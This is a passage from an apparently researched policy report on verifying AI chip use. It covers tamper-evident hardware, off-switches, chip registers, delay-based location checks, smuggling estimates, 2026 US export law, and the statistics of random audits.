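Existing chips could have a guarantee processor too. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for it, because the card handles a server's traffic with other servers and the operator can replace it. But the card doesn't carry the traffic on the faster links between neighbouring chips, so it gives a less complete picture than a processor built into the AI chip. Large cloud companies also have their own network systems, which would be expensive to replace. By a rough estimate, encrypting the traffic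 to other servers would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the traffic on the faster links would take about 3%.

A break-in leaves a trace or erases the keys, depending on the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper-response circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. If the enclosure is intact and the guarantee processor works as claimed, an auditor can rely on the certificates. The processor's design should therefore be public, and auditors could compare randomly selected processors with it. Another safeguard is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and accept the majority result.

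An operator has to pay to break into each enclosure, but an operator that finds a flaw in the guarantee processor's software may be able to exploit it across the entire fleet. Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking any chip whose guarantee processor has not installed an update within, say, three months. The verifier could then close a flaw everywhere, but an operator could delay the update and exploit the flaw for up to three months.

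### Off-switches spread over the chip

A guarantee processor gives attackers a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small *security blocks* across the AI chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing, and stops performing it when its permission runs out.

When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the operator sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature, adds the agreed amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip's calculations go wrong. A licence is useless to any other block, and the operator can't reuse it because the next request will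 contain a different number.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100. Ansari considers this budget tight, because protecting against known physical attacks would require more circuitry in every block.

The large number of blocks makes physical attacks expensive for each chip. Petrie expects that an attacker would need to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. If an attacker had to disable 5,000 blocks and succeeded with each one 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of the chips would survive. The design is meant to withstand a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Defeating the blocks would therefore have to cost more than $100,000 per chip, which is over three times the price of an H100.

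A single attack could still compromise many chips. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences for every chip that accepts it, and a back door in the design would affect the whole production run. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches, approval by several parties, and a mixture of block designs, some of which use no cryptography. Accidents could also hurt honest operators. Losing all copies of the signing key would permanently disable the chips, and a long network failure could stop them until licences arrived by another route.

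An auditor can infer that a working chip has a licence, unless someone has defeated the blocks. The licence does not show what the chip has computed. A failed attack on the blocks would probably break the chip, but a successful one might go unnoticed. The auditor could check for a successful attack by restarting a randomly chosen chip and withholding its licence, because an unaltered chip would then not work. The blocks have to be part of a chip's original design, so they cannot be added to the operator's present 100,000 chips.

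### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware as "currently deployable" (a production system or functional prototype exists), "near-term" (only engineering work remains), "requires R&D" (the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype), or "speculative" (there is no clear route to implementation). Physical inspection is currently deployable. Attestation based on existing commercial features is near-term, but attestation that could withstand a state with physical access requires R&D, as do FlexHEG and off-switches. Ansari does not rate seals separately.

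These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, not the result of tests or a survey of experts. Ansari chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. Secret work by governments or chip companies may be ahead of what has been published.

The timetables also depend on rough estimates. Ansari cites one for on-chip mechanisms that totals 5.5 to 8 years, including the time for the chips to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the chip, with one to four years to change all leading designs and then 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Onni Aarne contributed to both.

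Adding hardware to existing chips would be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a FlexHEG device for checking location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Petrie and Aarne expect usable results in one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure that could go into existing data centres. They estimate that this would take two to ten person-years of work if existing methods are good enough. They put the cost of a complete working FlexHEG system at $10 million to $100 million.

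They also wanted FlexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That now looks unlikely. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the FlexHEG or off-switch designs or tested them against physical attacks. Further delay matters because governments can most easily require new hardware while only a few companies make advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage erodes by about 2032.

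The shortage of proven hardware helps explain why Ansari would accept hardware that a state can defeat, as long as the attack leaves evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets a much higher target for agreements between states. Verification and enforcement should make violations several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. The paper also says that weaker measures can still be useful in combination. Ansari's standard is more practical for a covert adversary, because the operator has to fear the inspection as well as pay for the attack.

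### Whether to trust the chips

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, doubt that the security features in current AI chips or the next generation will be robust. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial trusted hardware. Chip companies compete on speed and release dates, so they often give security lower priority, and they rarely invite leading outside specialists to attack their products. Nvidia's AI chips also lack a separate area devoted to security, which would be simpler to protect. In an agreement between rivals, the verifier may also distrust the factory that makes the chips.

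A chip with a flaw that no update can fix must be replaced. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. They say existing security features might be secure enough, and some products have improved. Breaking secure boot on an up-to-date iPhone, for example, is much harder than it was in the early 2010s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls existing AI chips "likely insecure" against the most capable states, partly because they do not appear to have undergone extremely rigorous testing.

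FlexHEG's designers accept much of this criticism. A guarantee processor on the data path can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's internal workings. The processor can also be simple, slow and open to inspection, which a leading AI chip can't be. Baker and colleagues likewise find that separate devices avoid the worst problems, although such devices also have a poor security record.

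This makes much of the security depend on the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues want one that can resist even highly motivated states. They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and find it hard to estimate what each additional enclosure would cost the attacker.

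The cost of defeating each enclosure once an attacker has learned how, k, is unknown, but it matters more than whether a state can open one. If k is $500, defeating 10,000 single-chip enclosures adds $5 million to the attacker's costs, and if k is $50,000, it adds $500 million. Security tests should therefore measure how long a team takes to defeat its hundredth enclosure as well as its first, and whether an inspector can detect the tampering afterwards.

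A weakness planted during design would undercut even a good result. Petrie and Aarne point out that states subject to verification may help design and manufacture the system, and could make the enclosure vulnerable to an attack that only they know about. The attack might then be cheap to repeat. FlexHEG needs supply-chain checks as much as AI chips do, but these checks are more manageable for a small processor with a public design.

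For the operator's existing chips, the verifier should therefore start with seals, cameras and tamper-evident enclosures, and treat attestation as supporting evidence. It can add guarantee processors once they have passed independent attacks, and require off-switches only in future chips, if the parties can agree on who issues the licences. Each choice leaves different work for the auditor:

| Hardware | Can existing chips have it? | Result of tampering | Cost of defeating it | Audit still needed |
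|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and tamper-evident enclosures | Yes | Visible trace | One-off to learn, then work on each enclosure | Inspect a random sample of enclosures; check computation separately |
| Tamper-responding enclosures | Probably, if cooling and repairs allow | Erased keys or a disabled chip | As above, with the risk of losing chips | Investigate silent devices; test the sensors in a random sample |
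| Identity from a stored key | Only if the chip already has one | Possibly none, if someone copies the key | Mostly per chip | Match sampled chips to their identities and look for signs of tampering |
| Identity from a physical unclonable function in the enclosure | Yes, with a new enclosure | Device can no longer sign | Mostly per enclosure; one-off if shared firmware leaks | Investigate failed signatures; inspect a random sample of enclosures |
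| Built-in attestation | Only if the chip already has it | Failed start or invalid report, but possibly none if someone extracts the key | One-off for shared flaws; per chip for keys | Inspect sampled chips; account for time without attested jobs |
| FlexHEG | Possibly, through the network card | Visible trace, erased keys or a disabled chip | Per enclosure; one-off for software flaws or planted weaknesses | Inspect enclosures; compare sampled processors with the public design; check the origin of outside data |
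| Off-switches | No | Failed attacks probably break the chip; successful ones may leave no alarm | Per chip; one-off for a stolen signing key or a back door | Examine sampled chips at manufacture; restart sampled chips without a licence; check computation separately |

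## Registering the chips and tracking where they are

A random audit can check only the chips on the verifier's register. Suppose the operator has 100,000 registered chips and keeps another 10,000 at a site it never declared. A random sample of registered chips will include none of the hidden ones, whether it has 22 chips or 22,000. Seals and attestation don't help, because no auditor will visit the undeclared site to check them. The verifier therefore needs to register chips before the operator owns them and to detect when a registered chip has moved.

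### Building the register

The factory is the best place to start registering chips, because few companies can make advanced ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at manufacture and recording its owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests adding a unique physical identifier to each chip during production and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers. Advanced chips are so difficult to make that a secret factory is unlikely to produce untracked "ghost chips" of similar quality. A known factory could still leave some chips off the register, so its production records also need checking.

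Both parties to a sale should report it. If a distributor reports selling 5,000 chips to the operator, but the operator confirms receiving only 4,200, the distributor has to account for the other 800. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest holder in the chain of custody is responsible for a diverted chip, which gives each company a reason to check the next company in the chain.

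Current US law is more lenient. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers or through distributors that supply many small resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they know it intends to divert the chips. But they must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning of a reseller's plans.

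The register also needs proof that discarded chips no longer work. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the operator with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If it could remove chips from the register just by declaring them destroyed, it could hide more than 2,000 working chips in five years. An auditor should therefore collect the discarded chips or watch their destruction. A dead chip can't sign a challenge, so the auditor would have to identify it by its physical markings.

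### Random checks of the chain of custody

An auditor can check the register by picking chips at random and comparing their entries with the invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts that track them from the factory to the data centre. Companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership structures, so Avellar and Grunewald rate the check's effectiveness as low when it is used alone.

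They rate random return requests much higher. The verifier names a chip by its serial number, and the holder has to send it to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A holder that has sold the chip abroad will struggle to get it back in time. But an air courier can cross a border in a day, so the verifier should also check where the parcel came from. Embassy staff need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

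If the verifier requested 200 chips a year, that would be less than half the number the operator already replaces. The verifier could lend the operator substitutes while the chips are away. The method is harder to use with sealed enclosures because removing a chip means breaking the seal. An auditor would have to attend the removal or ask for the whole enclosure.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

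Delay-based location verification checks where a chip is without anyone touching it. It adds a timer to the signed challenge that identifies a chip: a *landmark server* at a known place sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, so this time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, this rules out mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 km away at its nearest point. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier that suspects a radio link should allow for 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

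Hanoi is a harder case because it is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. To show that a chip there is not in China, a landmark in the city would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually closer than its reply time suggests, and a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

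Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine their measurements into one estimate. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud machine in which the delays ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 landmarks that responded reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its registered location was wrong, so the verifier also needs to confirm where its landmarks are.

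Satellite positioning would be more precise in the open, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that satellite signals often can't get through data-centre walls and that attackers can fake them. Delay-based checks are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

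### Silent chips and copied keys

A chip can reply only when it is running and connected, so the check misses chips in warehouses and on ships. This is a serious gap because investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The verifier could set a deadline, perhaps 60 days after shipment, for each new chip to reply from its registered site.

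Even after a chip is installed, the verifier can't tell from its silence whether it is broken, in storage, cut off by a network fault, or running in another country without a connection to the landmarks. If 1% of the operator's chips were silent on an ordinary day, the verifier would have 1,000 to account for. It could pick some at random and ask the operator to produce them.

An operator can also tamper with the timing. Delaying the reply enlarges the area where the chip might be, possibly to the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious. Making a distant chip seem close is harder, but a verifier usually has to allow some extra time so that correctly located chips with slow connections can pass. A chip with an unusually fast private line could use that allowance to reply from farther away. Someone who controls a landmark server could falsify the measurement directly.

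The most serious attack is again to copy the chip's key, because a computer near the landmark could then reply in the chip's place. Without the key, that computer would have to forward the challenge to the real chip, and the extra distance would cause a detectable delay. James Petrie, one of FlexHEG's designers, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and would be difficult to remove. Petrie and colleagues expect stronger protection of the key to make location checks much more trustworthy than with existing chips.

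Avellar and Grunewald would run delay-based checks continuously, use video inspections to corroborate them, and reserve site visits for high-risk exports and suspicious results. A visit is the best way to expose a copied key. If the key still responds to remote checks but the operator can't produce the chip, the operator can't plausibly blame a network fault. The remote checks help the verifier decide where to send its few inspectors.

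### Chips already outside any register

A new register would miss the chips that smugglers have already moved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip may count as more than one.

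Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived, then raised it by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion had become public. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

The other calculation started with the grey market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. That gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the simulated results from both methods, giving more weight to the first.

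The two methods give similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rest on thin evidence. Epoch AI based its assumed detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and concedes that the evidence doesn't show whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 80%. Two cases, involving Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged total, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court.

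The Megaspeed case also shows why a count of chips needs to be checked against a register. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says Nvidia "counted every one" of the chips deployed. A register of transfers could show whether Megaspeed had sold the other 50,000 or so, stored them or moved them elsewhere.

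Ten thousand hidden chips would be less than 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate. An operator could buy that many on the grey market and leave all its registered chips in place. The verifier could encourage late registration by temporarily waiving penalties, but the holders with the most to hide would be the least likely to come forward.

### Small sites and rented compute

Some proposals require registration only for sites above a certain size, so an operator could avoid it by spreading its chips over many small sites. This used to be impractical for training because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast links. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of a model for many steps before the sites average their results over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that these methods tolerate unreliable connections and in some settings outperform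 ordinary training.

Spreading a training run across many small sites still makes it more expensive. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a training run of 10^25 operations at sites too small to need registration under the strictest proposal. At ordinary internet speeds, the hardware cost about three times as much as in one data centre. Distributed training is less efficient because the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, compressing the exchanged data loses some information, and small sites lack the memory for large models. Efficiency falls further as the number of sites grows.

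These costs are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from much smaller experiments, most of which used 16 or fewer copies of a model. The finding that dispersed training can exceed existing legal thresholds is more certain than the exact costs.

The extra expense of dispersing hardware adds to c in the condition for deterrence. If a forbidden run needs $20 million of hardware at one site and $60 million when dispersed, c rises by $40 million, which in the earlier example cut the required detection probability from one third to one fifth. The operator accepts the expense because small sites are harder to find, so the actual detection probability may fall more than the required one.

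Registering chips instead of sites removes much of the advantage of dispersing them. The operator could move 2,500 registered chips into 100 small buildings, but the audit could still select them from the register. Dispersed training also needs more chips, which the operator would have to obtain. Rahman expects a chip register with location checks to be highly effective against private operators and moderately effective against states. The main gap is older chips without location checks, which the operator could combine with registered ones in the same run.

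If a size threshold is unavoidable, Rahman would apply it to memory as well as processing speed, which raises the cost of the simulated evasion by roughly half. Whistleblower rewards would also help, because hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report the scheme.

An operator can also rent chips from other companies. Ansari describes "compute structuring", in which a customer splits a training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, four providers could each supply 3 × 10^25 without reporting anything, although the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. Avellar and Grunewald suggest calculating each customer's total from billing and usage records, with providers sharing information. The register should therefore include large tenants as well as owners.

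Ansari also cites a broader objection from the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling all such infrastructure. This goes too far while large training runs still need specialised chips from a few factories, but it would be much more persuasive if ordinary computers could do the same work.

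### US law in December 2026

The United States has no general register of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has export records, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up past shipments and don't show which chips are at a site today.

The Chip Security Act could partly fill this gap, but it was still a bill in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Congressional leaders have since cleared it, with few changes, for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law.

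The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a list of acceptable mechanisms that includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The department could choose these, location checks or another option. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not have to.

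Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. The objection is sound, because an operator that knows the date of an audit can bring chips back for it or move incriminating equipment away. The department would need to require random selection and short notice in the detailed rules.

The other measure, a Commerce Department rule, is already in force. On 19 November 2026, it extended export controls to Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote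 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

For the operator with 100,000 chips, 750 is less than 1% of the fleet. Splitting the 750 into groups of about 19 across its 40 sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds up capacity at linked data centres that work as a single pool. It is less clear how the rule applies to a customer who rents small amounts from unrelated providers and combines them.

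The rule requires exporters to obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight. Chips already installed can also need authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule thus pressures companies to keep better records of who uses their chips. But it also abolished a programme that required approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

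### The industry's objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

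Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the objection. On 30 November, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the identity and location of chips during US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will inspect equipment at customers' sites.

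This shows that tracking cooperative customers is feasible, but it provides little evidence about customers who want to deceive the system. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software runs on the customer's servers and sends data to Nvidia. The software can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the two newest generations, which excludes the H100. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or how it will check locations during an audit.

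The industry also worries that foreign buyers may fear surveillance or remote shutdown and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that delay-based checks need no off-switch, reveal only a chip's approximate location and don't expose its data. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the device measures its own distance from a landmark and certifies only that it is in a permitted area. Reliable checks might increase sales by making the US government more willing to allow exports to countries where it fears smuggling.

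These replies address the privacy of the measurement better than they address who controls it. A foreign government may accept that a delay reveals very little and still object to a US company running the servers, holding the records and sharing them with US officials. An agreement between states would need landmarks and a register that all the parties could inspect.

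## Calculating how many audits are needed

Suppose the operator has altered or sold b of the N chips on the register, and an auditor checks n chips drawn at random. The audit misses the violation only if every chip in the sample is sound. The first chip is sound with probability (N − b)/N. If it is, N − b − 1 of the remaining N − 1 chips are sound, and so on for each draw. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing the violation, so the detection probability is:

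P = 1 − (N − b)/N × (N − b − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − b − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the *hypergeometric* formula. It is exact but awkward to calculate by hand. If the sample is small compared with the fleet, removing a few chips hardly changes the proportions, so every fraction is close to 1 − f, where f = b/N is the violating share. That gives a simpler formula:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1,000 of the operator's 100,000 chips are in violation, f is 1%. A sample of 300 misses all of them with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the detection probability is 95.1%. The exact formula gives the same result to one decimal place.

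Turning the formula round gives the number of checks for a chosen probability:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

Finding a 0.1% violation, or 100 chips, with 95% probability takes 2,994 checks, about ten times as many as for 1%. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) explains a shortcut called the Rule of Three and applies it to checking elections for fraud. The sample should be large enough to contain three bad items on average for 95% confidence, or about five for 99%.

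The shortcut overestimates the number of checks needed when very few chips are altered. If ten of 100,000 chips are altered, it gives 30,000 checks, while Rivest's corrected version, N(1 − e^(−3/b)), gives about 26,000. If only one is altered, the auditor would have to check 95,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### A share of the fleet or a number of chips

The simpler formula doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. If 1% of the fleet is in violation, a sample of 300 will detect it about 95% of the time, provided the fleet is much larger than the sample. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough however much sand there is.

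But 1% of a larger fleet is more chips, and a forbidden training run needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share. The same 300 checks therefore protect much less well against a fixed number of missing chips as the fleet grows:

| Chips in the fleet | Chips in a 1% violation | Chance of finding a 1% violation | Chance of finding 1,000 violating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
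| 100,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 95% | 3% |

Rivest calculates that a 1% sample gives 95% confidence of finding a bad item only if there are at least 300 of them. That threshold is the same for a fleet of 10,000 chips as for one of 10 million, but the number of checks grows from 100 to 100,000. A rule such as "inspect 1% of all chips" is therefore wasteful for large fleets if the smallest violation that matters involves thousands of chips.

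### Checks that can miss

These figures assume that the auditor always recognises a violating chip. If the auditor recognises one with probability s, the *sensitivity* of the check, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − sf)^n

At 80% sensitivity, 300 checks have a 91% chance of finding a 1% violation, instead of 95%. The verifier can restore the 95% chance by running 373 checks, about a quarter more.

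This works only if the misses are independent, so that a test that overlooks one altered chip may still catch the next. If there is instead a 20% chance that the operator has a trick that fools the test every time, the detection probability is 80% of 95%, or 76%, and extra checks cannot raise it above 80%.

The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case are closer to this second situation. An inspector who only read serial numbers would have passed every one, and checking 3,000 would have been no better than checking 300. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and then powering up the chip to obtain a cryptographic attestation. If 1% of the chips were dummies that looked perfect, an auditor who did this for 100 of the 300 sampled chips would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Using a variety of tests can therefore improve detection more than enlarging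 the sample.

### A quantity that matters and a deadline

Before calculating a sample size, the verifier has to decide how large a violation it must detect and how soon. The IAEA settled both questions for nuclear material decades ago. It defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its *timeliness goals* for detecting the loss of that much are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for material that would need further enrichment or time in a reactor.

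A significant quantity of chips is harder to define because the operator can use fewer chips for longer. At the H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, 1,000 chips would complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 116 days, and 500 chips would take 231 days. These estimates are cautious because real runs operate well below peak speed and would take longer. The quantity to protect should therefore be measured in chip-days, about 116,000 in this case.

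Running more slowly on fewer chips does little to help the operator avoid detection. If the auditor checks 100 of the 100,000 chips each month, it has about a 98% chance of finding the run at either speed, because a run on half as many chips takes twice as long, so the auditor makes twice as many checks. Shavit reaches a similar result for his more detailed design, in which a longer run improves the chance of evasion by less than 5%. These results depend on a used chip remaining recognisable, through a log or a broken seal, until the auditor checks it.

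The deadline for detecting a violation can matter more than the total number of checks. If a verifier spreads 300 checks evenly over a year, it makes 25 a month. That gives it a 22% chance of finding a 1% violation within one month, 53% within three months, and 62% by the end of the 116-day run. To reach 95% within three months, the verifier needs 300 checks every quarter, or 1,200 a year.

Doing all 300 on one day each year would be even worse, since no audit could catch a violation that began the next day for almost a year. Regular draws avoid this if chips that have already been checked stay in the pool. Otherwise, an operator that knows an inspected chip won't be drawn again can misuse it freely.

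### Drawing sites instead of chips

A random draw of 300 chips will almost certainly include some from each of the operator's 40 sites. If the auditor has to travel to the chips, that means 40 visits. It would be cheaper to pick ten sites at random and check 30 chips at each.

Checking chips at only ten sites is safe only if the violation is spread out. If every site is missing 1% of its chips, 300 checks across ten sites still find the violation about 95% of the time. But if all 1,000 missing chips come from one site, the auditor has only a 25% chance of going there, and checking more chips at the other sites won't help. An operator that knows the method will therefore concentrate its cheating at one site.

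The exact formula is useful here because the number of sites is small. To have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of four bad sites among 40, the auditor must visit 21. The Rule of Three would give 30.

Random return requests avoid this problem, because the verifier can draw all 300 chips from the whole register without visiting 40 sites. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, puts the cost of each check at about $200, on top of fixed costs of nearly $11 million a year for a worldwide programme. Most of that $11 million pays for staff at 30 offices.

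Unlike inspecting chips sent by parcel, visiting a site can reveal a large loss without any sampling. If the building is too small for the 20,000 chips supposedly inside it, an inspector can tell that some are missing without checking serial numbers.

### Seventy inspections a month per million chips

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), Onni Aarne and Grunewald base their estimate on site visits by accredited private auditors. They calculate that about 70 visits a month per million AI chips would give a 95% probability of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips (0.005% of their purchase price), or roughly $3,000 per visit. They regard the cost as an upper bound because competing auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods.

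One visit can cover thousands of chips, so finding one random chip this way could be feasible even though the earlier formula required checking 95% of the fleet to find a single altered chip. But Aarne and Grunewald describe an inspection as counting the servers and examining a few more closely, and an auditor could easily overlook one missing chip among 20,000. The estimate is more convincing for losses large enough to change the server count.

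In a simple model, the chance of detecting a diversion depends heavily on the size of the site. Seventy inspections a month make 420 in six months. The model assumes that each inspection is an independent draw, that a site's chance of selection is proportional to the number of chips it holds, and that a visit always reveals a diversion. A site with a share w of the million chips then receives at least one visit with probability 1 − (1 − w)^420. This probability reaches 95% for a site with about 7,100 chips. It is 65% for a site with 2,500 chips, the average for the operator in the running example, and 19% for a site with 500.

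Aarne and Grunewald may weight the sites differently, but any method with so few visits has to leave many small sites unvisited. The average across all chips can still be 95% if most chips are at large sites. But if half of the million chips were at sites of 20,000 chips and half at sites of 500, the average in the simple model would be only 59%.

Raising every site to 95% takes about three expected visits per site in six months, which is the Rule of Three again. The cost therefore rises with the number of sites, as the next table shows for a million chips at sites of equal size:

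| Chips per site | Number of sites | Chance of a visit in six months at 70 a month | Visits a month for 95% | Cost per year at about $3,000 a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,100 | 141 | 95% | 70 | $2.5 million |
| 2,500 | 400 | 65% | 200 | $7 million |
| 500 | 2,000 | 19% | 1,000 | $36 million |

Dispersing the chips to sites of 500 raises the cost of the audits 14-fold to $36 million, which is still less than 0.1% of the cost of the chips. Finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, according to Aarne and Grunewald, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Covering all 20.2 million frontier AI chips at the original rate of 70 visits a month per million chips would take about 17,000 visits a year.

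A fixed schedule could cover all 2,000 small sites with 2,000 visits every six months instead of 6,000, but after its visit each site would be safe from audit until the next round. Random selection removes this safe period because any site can be visited again at any time, and these repeat visits account for part of the 4,000 extra visits.

Return requests can also cover small sites. If the operator has sold all 500 chips at a site, a request for any one of them exposes the loss. If it has kept 50 to show to visitors, a randomly requested chip still has a 90% chance of being missing. At $200 each, 1,000 requests a month would cost $2.4 million a year, or about $13 million including the fixed costs in CNAS's budget.

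### Chips to inspect for each training run

Shavit starts from the training run that the verifier wants to find. The chips save their weight snapshots at random times, and a single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to prove the violation. The number of chips to check in each monitoring period is at least:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))) × Tₘ/T

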